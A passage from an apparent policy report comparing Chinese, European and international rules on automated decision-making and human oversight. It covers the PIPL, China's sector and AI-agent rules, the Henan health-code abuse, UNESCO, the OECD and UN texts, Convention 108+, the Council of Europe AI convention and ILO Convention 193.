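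Appeals are the most practical answer to the pessimistic experiments because an appeal can bring in new information. The JRC researchers deliberately gave their professionals only facts that the AI also had. In a real appeal, a claimant can explain, for example, that a bank deposit was a loan. HIIG, a German research institute, similarly concludes from a case study of lending that human judgment matters most in ambiguous cases. An appeals officer who hears new facts may well catch more than 45% of the errors, but none of these experiments tested that.

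Better working conditions may also help. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends telling overseers clearly that they may override the system, showing them its confidence and limits when they decide, and making sure that speed targets do not penalise them for overrides. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests helping users form accurate expectations of the system. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, first taking an implicit association test, which measures unconscious associations, could make people 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes about the job. These remedies are promising, but an organisation that adopts them still needs to check whether its own reviewers catch more errors.

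### Testing oversight first

Green proposes that before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show empirical support for the form of oversight it plans. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German research institute ZEW, similarly proposed that nobody should rely on human oversight under the AI Act if tests find that it fails to prevent harm or makes it worse. The Parliament Magazine's version would add randomised trials to the assessments that high-risk systems must pass anyway. If oversight could not prevent a system's biases, the system would have to stay off the market in its current form. The final Act requires providers to design systems so that people can oversee them, but it does not require a trial showing that this oversight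 works. The JRC researchers suggest studying oversight in practice in the Act's regulatory sandboxes, where companies test systems under a regulator's supervision.

A useful trial would compare the software alone, people alone, and people using the software, on cases where the correct result is known. Without the people-only group, an agency might reject a tool that makes mistakes but still improves on its unaided staff. Laws rarely require proof that those staff are accurate, so testing only the software could leave a less accurate human procedure in place.

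The size of the trial depends on how small a difference it must detect. An agency would need about 2,600 cases decided by both the software and the reviewer to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 10 to 11.5 errors in 100, at the usual 5% significance level. At three minutes a case, the reviewer's part would take 130 hours, plus the time to establish the correct answers and run the people-only group. A ministry or a large bank could run a trial of this size, but the invented employer could not, because it has only 1,000 applicants.

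The software's provider could run one trial for all its customers, but its reviewers might have more time and better training than the customers' staff. Recruitment is also harder to test because it has few agreed correct answers. A trial could still test whether reviewers notice a wrong date or a missing qualification, and whether their choices shift when the software favours one group.

A good trial result may also not last, because reviewers who are alert for two weeks may be less so after a year of mostly correct recommendations, and a software update can change which errors they must catch. Levitina therefore argues for continuous assessment of human control, and the JRC researchers recommend monitoring the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions. Checking regular samples would cost less than repeating the trial, but someone would need the power to suspend the tool if the results got worse.

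## China's rules on automated decisions

China's main rule on automated decisions depends less on whether a human was involved than the European one does. It gives people some rights whether or not an employee took part, and human involvement matters only when someone wants to refuse a decision. The rule is in the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), which the national legislature passed on 20 August 2021 and which took effect that November. Regulators and the Supreme People's Court have issued more specific rules for online platforms, courts, banks and AI agents.

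### The definition in Article 73

Article 73 of the *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (translated by Creemers and Webster, 2021) defines automated decision-making as using computer programs "to automatically analyze or assess" someone's behaviour, habits, interests or financial, health, credit or other status, and to make decisions. The definition does not specify how much of the work the program must do. It presumably includes some decisions in which people take part, because Article 24 refers separately to decisions made *solely* by automated means, and "solely" would be superfluous if all automated decisions were made without people.

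Article 73's definition requires the program to assess the person. Software that rejects an application because it arrived after the deadline does not assess the applicant, so it probably falls outside the definition, though the GDPR can cover it if the effect is serious. In this respect Article 73 is closer to the EU's 1995 directive, which also required an evaluation of personal aspects.

Article 73 defines the term, although the constitutional lawyer Xixin Wang writes in *China* (2026), a report in the Italian Journal of Public Law, that Article 24 leaves it "undefined". This is true of Article 24 itself but misleading about the law as a whole. Wang's broader point is that no national law defines an automated *administrative* decision, a phrase that only academics use. Article 73 does not define "decision" either, so a Chinese court could face the same difficulty as the judges in the SCHUFA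 and Pintarich cases.

The State Administration for Market Regulation's technical standard *Security requirements for automated decision making based on personal information* (March 2025) splits automated decision-making into two steps. In the first, "feature generation", a program works out characteristics such as someone's credit status. The second is the decision that uses those characteristics as input. Bygrave divided profiling in much the same way. The Chinese standard sets requirements for both steps, and special requirements for education and jobs, credit and insurance, welfare eligibility, and labour relations.

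The standard has applied since October 2025, but it is only recommended, so a company does not break the law merely by ignoring it. It is also meant for organisations that make automated decisions, so a credit agency that only calculates scores could argue, as SCHUFA did, that its customers make the decisions.

### The three paragraphs of Article 24

The first paragraph of Article 24 applies to every automated decision, however minor. The organisation must guarantee that its decision-making is transparent and its results are fair. It must not set unreasonably different prices or other trading conditions for different people.

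Suppose a travel app charges a regular customer 520 yuan for a hotel room and a new customer 450 yuan for the same room on the same night. The company may call the lower price a welcome discount, which could be reasonable. It would be much harder to defend raising the regular customer's price because her history shows that she never compares prices and so seems unlikely to notice. The PIPL does not define "unreasonable", so a court would have to find out why the algorithm set the two prices.

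Few people would sue over 70 yuan, but if the app overcharged 100,000 customers by that amount each, it gained 7 million yuan. Article 70 lets public prosecutors and designated consumer organisations sue when a violation affects many people. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court confirmed that operators are liable if unreasonable differential treatment by an algorithm causes harm, according to *China's Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Ruling Guidance* (Lv, 2026).

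The second paragraph covers personalised marketing and content. A company that uses automated decision-making to send people information or advertisements must offer them either a version that is not based on their personal characteristics or a convenient way to refuse. This duty applies even if the effect on them is not serious.

The third paragraph is closest to Article 22 of the GDPR. When a decision made using automated decision-making has "a major influence on the rights and interests of the individual", she can demand an explanation and can refuse to let the organisation make such a decision solely by automated means.

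The word "solely" (仅) appears in the right to refuse but not in the right to an explanation. The natural reading is that a person can ask for an explanation even if an employee made the final decision with the software's help. If so, all 1,000 applicants to the invented employer could ask how the software had affected their applications, including the 400 whom the recruiter considered. The employer could answer that its recruiter decided about those 400, so automated decision-making did not produce the result. That argument is weaker than it would be under the GDPR, because the Chinese definition of automated decision-making does not exclude decisions that involve a person.

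The 600 applicants whom the software rejected could also refuse the decision. Article 24 does not specify whether they must do so before the decision is made or can wait until they learn of it. Unlike South Korea's law, it also does not specify what the employer must do next. The employer would presumably have to let a person reconsider the application, but it might close the application instead. Article 16 forbids organisations to withhold a product or service because somebody refuses consent, but a job is not a product or service, and refusing an automated decision is different from refusing consent.

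The PIPL also has no test of meaningful human involvement. If an applicant refused to accept an automated rejection, the employer could have a recruiter confirm it in five seconds, and the applicant would have to persuade a court that software alone had still made the decision.

### What resembles the GDPR and what differs

The PIPL shares several features with the GDPR: an article on automated decisions, a threshold for serious effects, the word "solely", and coverage of organisations abroad that offer products to people in the country or analyse their activities. These similarities suggest that the Chinese drafters used European law as a model, but do not show which European text they followed for each provision.

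| | GDPR | PIPL |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point for significant decisions by software alone | Forbidden unless an exception applies | Allowed until the person refuses |
| Exceptions | Contract, authorisation by law, explicit consent | None to the right to refuse in Article 24 |
| Safeguards | Human intervention, a hearing and a way to contest, under the contract and consent exceptions | An explanation and the right to refuse |
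| Unreasonable price differences | No specific rule | Forbidden |
| Maximum fine | 4% of worldwide turnover, or €20 million if higher | 50 million yuan or 5% of annual revenue, in grave cases |

The most important difference from the EU's rules is that China gives people a right to refuse automated decisions rather than banning them. A Chinese employer may use software to reject applicants until somebody objects, so an applicant who never learns that software rejected her has less protection than in the EU. Applicants who do object are in some ways better off, because a Chinese bank cannot answer that automation was necessary for the contract or that the applicant agreed to it in the application form.

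The PIPL is also stricter about advance assessment. Article 55 requires an impact assessment before any use of personal information for automated decision-making, whether or not the effects are serious. The organisation must assess whether the processing is lawful and necessary, how it affects people, and whether the protective measures match the risk. It must keep the report for at least three years. A regulator could then inspect the report, but the law does not require the organisation to show it to the people affected.

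If someone sues for damages under Article 69, the organisation is liable unless it proves that it was not at fault. Under the Supreme People's Court's opinions of September 2026, a claimant must generally prove fault for harm caused by AI. But Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that this rule applies only where existing law does not provide otherwise. The hotel guest, who has no access to the pricing algorithm, should therefore still benefit from Article 69.

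### Recommendation algorithms and delivery workers

In March 2022 China brought in separate rules for online services that use recommendation algorithms (translated in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*). The rules cover software that ranks, filters or pushes content and software that dispatches work, so they apply to food delivery apps as well as video feeds. They apply whether or not a person took part in a decision.

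Providers must let users switch off personalised recommendations and must explain any algorithm that has a major influence on users' rights. The rules also repeat the ban on unreasonable price differences. Under Article 20, a platform that dispatches workers must protect their pay, rest and holidays, and must improve the algorithms that allocate orders and determine pay, working hours, rewards and penalties.

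Article 20 avoids the problem of adding up many small decisions, which the Dutch courts faced with Uber's ride assignments. If a delivery app cuts the time allowed for an order from 35 to 32 minutes, a courier could hardly claim that any one order had a major influence on his rights. But over forty orders he has up to two hours less, and he may ride faster or skip his break to avoid penalties. Under Article 20, a regulator can object to the time limits without first deciding which order counts as the decision.

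The duties are vague, however. "Protecting rest" does not specify how many minutes a platform must allow per kilometre, and a courier has no clear right to have a person review a penalty. The EU's Platform Work Directive is narrower but more exact on this point, because it requires a human to decide on any suspension.

The aims in Article 1 of the 2022 rules include protecting citizens' rights, safeguarding national security and promoting socialist core values. Regulators can use the same powers to examine couriers' time limits and the news a platform recommends. Strict regulation in this field is therefore not evidence of concern for the people affected, though the labour provisions still have some value.

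### Judges and their software

Chinese courts use AI heavily but reserve judgments for people. Point 5 of the Supreme People's Court's *The Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) bars AI from replacing a judge's decision in any case, however far the technology advances. AI results are for reference only, and the person who decides remains accountable. Judges may choose whether to use the software and may stop using it at any time.

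The court's president, Zhang Jun, repeated the principle in his report to the national legislature in March 2026. Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) quotes him describing AI's role as "assistive" and reports that only judges can bear judicial responsibility.

The Chinese rule is looser than the French law of 1978, which barred courts from basing certain judgments on automated profiles. A Chinese judge may read the software's recommendation and agree with it. It is then hard to tell what the judge would have decided without the software, as with the risk score in the Wisconsin case.

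The 2022 opinions support software that finds similar cases, drafts documents, and warns when a judgment deviates from the usual criteria. These uses could make independent judgment harder. A judge might plan to impose a three-year sentence when the comparable cases found by the software average five. She may still impose three, but five is the easier choice if her superiors see the warning and ask only about deviations. The experiments on human review found the same kind of problem when disagreeing with the software took extra work. Such warnings fit badly with the principle that the software's output is only for reference, although consistency between courts is a legitimate aim, since a defendant's sentence should not depend on which judge gets the case.

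Shenzhen introduced an AI-assisted system in 2023 for case filing, document review, hearings and drafting. According to China Daily (2025), a state newspaper, it cut the time needed to prepare a document from an hour to under five minutes. The court has automated part of the judgment if a judge used to spend that time working out the reasons, but it has lost nothing of value if clerks spent it on formatting. Telling these cases apart would require data on how often judges change the drafts and whether they notice errors planted in them.

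According to the Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford, police, prosecutors, courts and defence lawyers across China use AI, but training is neither mandatory nor systematic, and China has no dedicated law on AI in criminal proceedings. The lack of systematic training is a weakness because the system's main safeguard is the judge's ability to disagree with the AI.

### Rules of 2025 and 2026 that keep a person in charge

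Recent Chinese rules for particular sectors often describe AI as an assistant, but they differ in how much they leave for people to decide. The most precise are for banks and insurers. The financial regulator's guiding opinions of 18 June 2026 contain two separate rules on the role of people in decisions. lcbackerblog's *National Financial Regulatory Administration Issues the "Guiding Opinions on the Secure Development"* (2026) reproduces the opinions in Chinese and English.

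1. If an AI technology is not explainable enough, an institution may use it in high-risk applications only as an auxiliary tool, and a person must make the final decision.
2. If an AI model contributes to a critical decision that affects customers' rights or has a substantial financial impact, the institution must include a step for human review. It must also keep the original data, the system's reasoning path and a record of which thresholds the case triggered.

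The second rule is useful because it preserves evidence about the cut-off, which applicants elsewhere rarely see. But the opinions do not specify what the reviewer must read or how long the review should take.

The first rule depends on what counts as high-risk, which differs between the English and Chinese versions. In the English version, credit approval and insurance claims appear to be high-risk whatever kind of AI the institution uses. The Chinese version is more naturally read as limiting the whole list to generative AI, which produces text or other content. On that reading, a conventional credit-scoring model is not automatically high-risk, although the bank must still assess its risks and the second rule can still apply.

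The rules for government offices are less definite. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), issued jointly with the national planning agency, give AI models a "supportive" role. Suggested uses include reviewing applications, assigning tasks and recommending how to handle law enforcement cases. For services to the public, departments must check the output, but manual review is only one suggested method, alongside automatic risk controls and comparing several models. An office could therefore check one model against another and claim to have followed the guidelines, but it would have less basis for claiming that an official had considered the case.

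In May 2026 three government bodies issued opinions on AI agents, systems that can plan and carry out tasks with some independence. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates them in full. They call for clear boundaries between three kinds of decision:

- decisions that only the user may make;
- decisions that an agent may make with the user's authorisation;
- decisions that an agent may make on its own.

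The user must also keep "the ultimate decision-making authority" over what an agent does autonomously. This works well for someone whose shopping agent is about to order a refrigerator, but it protects people less when an organisation uses an agent to make decisions about them. If a bank's agent assesses a loan application, the user is presumably the bank, so the bank has the final say and the rule does nothing for the applicant. The applicant would have to rely on the PIPL and the financial regulator's opinions.

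The agent opinions promote "medical assistance agents" for analysing images, reasoning about diagnoses and drafting treatment plans, but the item on healthcare does not require a doctor to make the final decision. For administrative approvals, too, the opinions refer only to assistance. These gaps do not establish that an agent may treat a patient or refuse a permit alone, because the document is a policy framework that leaves the exact boundaries for later.

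### The state as user

Under Article 33, the PIPL applies to state organs, except where its special provisions for them differ. None of those provisions concerns automated decisions, so Wang infers that Article 24 binds ministries as well as companies. On that reading, a citizen could demand an explanation of a serious automated decision and refuse one made by software alone. Article 34 also requires state organs to act within their statutory powers and procedures and to process no more personal information than their duties require.

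In practice these rights seem to have had little effect. Wang reports that no citizen has yet sued the government in China over an automated administrative decision, even though authorities use automation in public health, policing, financial regulation and other fields. It is hard to believe that everyone affected in a country of 1.4 billion people was satisfied or resolved their complaints in other ways, and even the best-known case of abuse did not lead to a lawsuit.

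#### The Henan health codes

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Chinese local governments worked with companies such as Alibaba and Tencent to give people a health code on their phones. A green, yellow or red code indicated the person's supposed risk, and the colour could determine whether they could travel or enter a building. In 2022, people affected by a banking fraud in Henan province planned to protest. According to Wang, the local government arbitrarily turned their codes red, which restricted their movement and kept them from demonstrating.

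News of this caused an outcry online. The authorities demoted a few low-ranking officials. Wang writes that the outcome left the impression that the PIPL was "more or less powerless" against the state.

The right to refuse decisions made solely by automated means would not have helped the protesters much, because officials caused the harm by using the system to turn codes red for a purpose unrelated to health. A rule requiring an official to approve every red code would have been useless if the same official had wanted to stop the protest. The better legal objections are that the authorities exceeded their duties under Article 34 and that the result was unfair under Article 24.

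The protesters had no independent body that could quickly restore their codes and question the people responsible. Under Article 68, a superior state organ or the departments responsible for data protection can order an authority to correct a violation, and the individuals responsible face sanctions. The article contains no equivalent of the large fines that companies risk. A senior official who approved of the abuse would have little reason to investigate it thoroughly.

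### Strong rules for platforms

Critics can cite Henan as evidence that China's rules on automated decisions restrain companies but not the government. The 2022 recommendation rules fit this description because they apply mainly to the private sector, according to AGORA's policy database entry *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022). Other governments have also misused automation, but Australians challenged Robodebt in court. Wang's report suggests that a Chinese citizen who brought a similar case would be the first to do so.

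There is nevertheless a good case for the platform rules. China regulated work-dispatching algorithms more than two years before the EU adopted its Platform Work Directive, and it explicitly banned unreasonable personalised prices, so customers don't have to argue from general principles. Its rules also avoid some of the difficult disputes about whether a person took part in a decision. They help couriers whose apps set impossible deadlines and customers who pay more because of their purchase history, if regulators enforce them.

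The rules have also become more detailed. Zhao, in *China's new AI rules*, describes a shift in 2026 from broad principles to operational, risk-based rules. More detail makes it easier to tell whether a company complied, but it does not give anyone a better way to challenge a state agency. China still has no comprehensive AI law. The State Council's 2026 legislative plan calls for faster work on AI legislation, according to PolicyCN's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. A law that let citizens effectively challenge automated administrative decisions in court would do more to address the problem in Henan than another requirement for human review.

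## Principles agreed in international bodies

Chinese and European law treat automated decisions differently, but China, the United States and the EU all endorsed the same principles on AI at the G20 summit in Osaka in 2019. Most international texts on the subject are not legally binding. Three are treaties that would bind the states that ratify them, but none was in force in early December 2026.

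### UNESCO's recommendation

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in November 2021. All 193 member countries at the time, including China, accepted it. The United States was not among them because it had left UNESCO in 2018. It rejoined in 2023 and announced in 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

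The recommendation allows people to rely on AI and even to cede control to it in limited contexts, but an AI system "can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability". Responsibility must always be attributable to a person or an existing legal entity. A company is a legal entity, so a bank can meet this requirement even if its software refuses loans without any employee's involvement, as long as the bank answers for the refusals.

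UNESCO's recommendation is stricter about grave decisions. Under it, people should not, as a rule, cede life and death decisions to AI, and "final human determination" should apply when a decision's effects are irreversible or hard to reverse. Canada's directive draws a similar line between its second and third impact levels. Canadian departments have a questionnaire to determine the level, but UNESCO has no test for whether an effect such as losing a home is hard to reverse.

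The invented employer's applicants would gain most from the recommendation's passage on transparency, which covers decisions that AI merely informs. All 1,000 should be able to learn the reasons for the decision and put their case to a member of staff who can review and correct it. That is more than Article 22 of the GDPR gives the 400 ranked applicants. However, the recommendation is only soft law. UNESCO asks its members to report on what they have done and offers them a method for assessing their readiness, but it cannot penalise a government that does nothing.

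### The OECD and G20 principles

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI principles in May 2019 and revised them in May 2024. By then they had 47 adherents, including the EU and several non-member countries.

The 2019 version of the OECD principle called on organisations that develop or run AI to have safeguards "such as capacity for human determination". In 2024 the OECD changed this to "capacity for human agency and oversight". A person can oversee thousands of automated outcomes without determining any of them, or even looking at them individually. The OECD probably did not mean to weaken the principle, since it also added that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. But a bank that monitors its loan software only through monthly statistics fits the new wording better than the old. Both versions introduce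 the phrase with "such as", so neither makes it a firm requirement.

People adversely affected by an AI system should get information that lets them challenge its output. "Output" includes predictions and recommendations, so the principle covers even a ranking that a recruiter only consults. Since 2024, however, organisations have needed to explain the logic behind the output in plain language only "where feasible and useful".

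In June 2019 the G20 adopted principles taken from the OECD's text, extending them to China, India, Russia and other large countries outside the OECD. The leaders called them "non-binding". The OECD's 2024 revision did not change the G20 text, so the G20's members have agreed to "human determination", while the OECD's adherents have agreed to "agency and oversight".

### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, both without a vote. The United States led the first, Resolution 78/265 of March, which covers civilian AI systems that "make or support decisions" affecting their users. It encourages notice, explanation and human oversight, such as review of automated decisions and human alternatives or effective redress. Because the last two are alternatives, a country could let people claim compensation after an automated refusal without ever giving them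 a human reviewer.

China led Resolution 78/311 of July, which is about helping developing countries with skills, infrastructure and access to AI. The resolution has no rule on decisions about individuals because it deals with a different subject, so the absence is not evidence that China opposed such rules.

In September 2024 the Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which governments commit to promoting "robust human oversight" of AI in compliance with international law. The compact does not define oversight or connect it with any particular kind of decision.

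The compact also led the Assembly to set up two bodies in August 2025, a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue, where governments and others exchange views, has sessions planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027, and human oversight is one of its topics. The panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel can report how often human reviewers catch a program's errors, but neither body can require anyone to employ a reviewer.

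### The right in Convention 108+

Article 9 of the Council of Europe's *Convention 108+*, the modernised data protection treaty of 2018, gives people a right to have their views considered before software alone makes a significant decision about them.

The convention is stricter than the GDPR in one respect, because this right has no exception for contracts or consent. The only exception is for decisions authorised by a law that contains suitable safeguards. But the organisation only has to consider the person's views. The invented employer could keep its automatic rejections if it first invited the 600 applicants to comment and took their comments seriously. In practice, it would need a person or very good software to read the replies.

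Article 9 also lets people obtain the reasoning behind data processing when an organisation applies the results to them. This right is not limited to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so the 400 ranked applicants could use it too. It closely resembles Article 3 of the French law of 1978.

The amended convention needs 38 ratifications to enter into force. It had 34 in May 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+* (2026), and the organisation's lists of treaty changes for September, October and November show no further ratifications. Britain, Ireland, the Netherlands and Sweden are among the countries that have signed but not ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol amending the Convention for the Protection of Individuals*. A few states, including Norway, have declared that they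 apply it provisionally.

Of the 34 states that have ratified the convention, 21 already apply the GDPR as members of the EU or the European Economic Area. Article 9 would therefore matter most in the other 13, which include Argentina, Armenia and Mauritius. Even there, people would rely mainly on national law and the national regulator, because the convention's committee evaluates states and does not decide individual complaints.

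### The Council of Europe's treaty on AI

Negotiators removed a right to human review from the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence before it opened for signature in September 2024. Amoroso (2025) traces how they did so in *Is There a Human Oversight Requirement in the AI Framework Convention?*

The first draft, from June 2022, gave people a right to human review whenever an AI system took or substantially informed a decision that could affect their rights or interests. That would have covered the invented employer's 600 rejections and probably its ranking of the other 400. By July 2023 the draft no longer included this right, though it still let people ask, where appropriate, to deal with a human instead of an AI system. By December that option was gone too, and only a bracketed mention of the importance of human review remained. The negotiators deleted that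 mention in the last round. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly unanimously asked for human review to be restored, without success.

Under the final Article 15, states must provide "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights" when an AI system significantly affects someone's human rights. Each state may decide which ones to provide.

The negotiators met in private, so the public record does not explain the change. Amoroso cites reports that the United States opposed any binding language on human involvement, and critics who thought the Europeans had weakened the text to attract signatures from outside Europe. If they did so for that reason, the concession has not yet achieved much, because the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel have all signed but none has ratified.

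#### The explanatory report

Human oversight remains in the commentary that accompanies the treaty, the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024). The report says that where an AI system takes or substantially informs a decision affecting human rights, safeguards "should, for instance, include human oversight", before or after the decision. The people responsible should have the necessary competence, training and authority. The report also suggests that an organisation could list the factors its system considers "when informing or making a decision".

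Amoroso concludes that none of this creates a duty, because the drafters wrote "should" and stated that the report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty. A court could still use the report to interpret Article 15, which is vague. He notes that the commentary on Convention 108+ has more legal weight because the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers expressly endorsed it.

Amoroso then argues that states owe such a duty anyway, because human rights law already obliges them to protect people from violations. He reasons that AI systems make errors that even their developers cannot predict, and that a person can usually prevent or reduce the harm. The experiments on human review suggest that this second claim is optimistic. But he does not think a human's presence is enough, because effective oversight also depends on the system's design, the overseer's competence and the organisation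 around them. A duty to provide effective oversight would therefore require much more of states than appointing an overseer.

#### Who has joined

The treaty had 21 signatories by October 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The EU ratified it in May and Bosnia and Herzegovina on 28 October, as the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) records. It needs five ratifications, including three by members of the Council of Europe. Once it has them, three months must pass, and it takes effect on the first day of the next month. It needs at least three more ratifications. The EU is not a member of the Council, so two of these must come from members. Even if all three came in December 2026, the treaty would not take effect before 1 April 2027.

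Governments must apply the treaty to public authorities but have more freedom over private companies. Norway declared that it will apply the same principles and obligations to private companies, while Ukraine chose to take "other appropriate measures". The EU will rely mainly on its AI Act, but it has postponed the Act's duties for recruitment software. An applicant to a private employer in the EU would therefore notice little difference if the treaty took effect next spring.

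States that join must report to a conference of all the parties on what they have done. The treaty gives individuals no international court or committee to complain to.

### The platform work convention

The International Labour Organization adopted Convention No. 193 on the platform economy on 12 June 2026. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) describes it as the first global treaty with binding labour standards for gig work. Littler's *ILO Adopts Convention Governing Platform Workers* reports that it passed by 406 votes to 8, with the United States voting against it. The votes were cast by individual delegates, and each member state has two for its government, one for employers and one for workers.

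The text, ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), applies to employees and self-employed people alike. States must require platforms to:

- inform workers, before they start, about automated systems that monitor or evaluate work or generate decisions about it;
- give a written explanation, on request, of significant decisions that adversely affect working arrangements and access to work;
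- review, on request and "as appropriate", decisions to withhold money, suspend or deactivate an account, or end the engagement.

The duties to explain and review cover decisions "generated by an automated decision-making system". The convention does not define that phrase, although it also uses it to define a platform. If Uber's software flags a driver for fraud and an employee confirms the suspension after a glance, the driver can argue that the system generated the decision. Uber can answer that the system generated only a warning. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* contrasts this wording with the "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR. The absence of "solely" from the convention helps the driver but does not settle the dispute.

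The convention requires "appropriate human involvement" in explanations and reviews. *Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* (2026), a legal analysis, refers to "meaningful human review", but the word "meaningful" does not appear in the convention's article, so a lenient government could accept a brief check.

Under the convention, software may also suspend a worker before any review, which the EU's Platform Work Directive does not allow. The convention would have given the Uber drivers whose accounts were automatically suspended a right to ask for a review, but it would not have prevented the suspensions.

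The online magazine Bot Populi criticises the duty to inform workers because it does not require platforms to disclose the objectives built into their algorithms, the kinds of data the algorithms use, or how much people are involved in supposedly automated processes. A courier may learn that an algorithm assigns orders, but not that it gives fewer orders to couriers who decline unpaid waiting time. Another article of the instrument requires states to protect platforms' commercially sensitive information, and a company could cite this requirement to refuse a fuller explanation.

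The convention binds a country only after that country ratifies it (Eurofound, *Adoption of ILO Convention No. 193*, 2026). It enters into force twelve months after the second ratification, so the earliest possible date is June 2027. Under the ILO's constitution, even a member that voted against a convention must submit it within twelve to eighteen months to the national body that could act on it, normally parliament. A state that ratifies the convention must report regularly, and a trade union can complain to the ILO if the state fails to comply.

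### Coverage and rights compared

| Text | Acceptance and legal force | Does it cover software that only informs a decision? | What does it give the person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO recommendation, 2021 | 193 states; not binding | Yes | No enforceable right; recommends reasons and a review by staff |
| OECD principles, 2019 and 2024 | 47 adherents in 2024; not binding | Yes | No enforceable right; recommends information for a challenge |
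| G20 principles, 2019 | G20 members; not binding | Yes | The same as the OECD's 2019 text |
| UN Resolution 78/265, led by the US | Adopted without a vote; not binding | Yes | No right; encourages notice, explanation and oversight |
| UN Resolution 78/311, led by China | Adopted without a vote; not binding | Not addressed | Nothing on individual decisions |
| Global Digital Compact, 2024 | Adopted without a vote; not binding | Not specified | No right |
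| Convention 108+, Article 9 | 34 of 38 necessary ratifications; not in force | Only for the right to the reasoning | A right to have one's views considered, and a right to the reasoning |
| AI Framework Convention, Article 15 | 21 signatories, 2 ratifications; not in force | Yes, if it significantly affects human rights | Safeguards that each state chooses |
| ILO Convention No. 193, Articles 13 and 15 | Adopted by 406 votes to 8; not in force | Yes for notice; doubtful for explanation and review | Notice, and an explanation and a review on request |

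The texts that most clearly cover advisory software mostly give the people affected no rights they can enforce. The main exception is the right in Convention 108+ to know the reasoning behind data processing, which could help all 1,000 applicants to the invented employer in a country that has put it into national law.

### Why wide agreement goes with loose wording

International bodies that work by consensus tend to choose wording that every government believes it already satisfies. If a draft UN resolution required a person to read every job application before an employer rejected it, Britain, Brazil, South Korea and China would have to change their laws or vote against it, because each generally lets software reject an applicant first and deals with objections afterwards. All four could support a resolution that called for "human oversight" instead without changing their laws.

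The history of the AI Framework Convention fits this explanation well, if the reports about the closed negotiations are right. But governments also have more respectable reasons for being vague. The convention's explanatory report says the drafters deliberately kept the principles very general so that states could apply them flexibly as circumstances changed. An exact rule can become harder to apply over time. For example, courts are still working out what "solely" means in a rule that the EU adopted in 1995.

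The ILO's convention shows that a text can win wide support without being completely vague. It covers one kind of work, so governments did not have to consider how each sentence would apply to tax offices and hospitals. An ILO convention also needs only a two-thirds majority, so the United States could vote against this one but not block it. Even so, the delegates qualified the most expensive duty, review, with "as appropriate".

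### Whether loose principles shape later law

Defenders of soft principles reply that they are a first step, because governments agree on general ideas, officials get used to them, and legislators later use them in laws. Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, who reported on the draft AI convention for the Parliamentary Assembly, similarly expected reporting, peer pressure and a "dynamic interpretation" by the parties to strengthen that treaty over time.

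The OECD's definition of an AI system is the best evidence that non-binding texts can shape binding law. It covers software that generates "predictions, content, recommendations or decisions". The AI Framework Convention, a treaty, adopted this definition, as LexBlog explains. The definition in the EU's AI Act, a binding regulation, closely matches it, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. A slower example is the ILO's 1997 code of practice, which discouraged decisions about workers based solely on automated processing. Twenty-nine years later, the ILO adopted a convention that deals with automated decisions, though only for platform workers.

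The success of the original Convention 108 does not show that a declaration would have done as well, because the convention was binding. The *Explanatory Report* to its modernised version describes it as the foundation of data protection law in over 40 European countries. Australia is a better test, because the preamble to its Privacy Act of 1988 refers to the OECD's non-binding privacy guidelines of 1980 as a basis for the law. Those guidelines had no rule on automated decisions, and Australia's privacy law will get its first on 10 December 2026. The guidelines may well have shaped the Australian statute, but if so, they probably also contributed to its lack of such a rule.

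International texts have also repeated what one government or region had already written. The rule on solely automated decisions reached Convention 108+ only after French and EU law had adopted it. Resolution 78/265, an American text, combines notice, explanation and human alternatives in much the same way as the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), published seventeen months before the General Assembly adopted the resolution.

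Definitions are also easier to adopt than duties. A legislature can copy the OECD's definition of an AI system without spending money, but a right to human review requires employers and ministries to pay reviewers. A country that wanted to adopt such a duty could start with UNESCO's passage on giving reasons for decisions and reviewing them. The passage applies whether AI made the decision or only informed it, and it requires a member of staff who can correct the result. The legislature would still have to decide which decisions are serious enough to be covered, how quickly the reviewer must answer, and what happens if no one does.

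## Chinese and Western official statements on human control

Governments rarely define "human control" of AI and can mean different things by it. China's president, Xi Jinping, used the phrase when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. He listed four questions that AI poses for humanity, including "How to ensure security when algorithm is part of decision making?" The other three were about living with thinking machines, dealing with ethical problems and spreading the benefits of AI. Later in the speech he urged countries to ensure "that AI is always under human control".

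### The wording of the question

In Chinese, the question is 当算法参与决策，安全如何保障? The verb 参与 means "take part in", but the official English version uses "is part of". *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance System* (2026), a machine translation edited by the newsletter Sinocism, is closer to the Chinese verb: "When algorithms take part in decision-making, how is safety to be guaranteed?"

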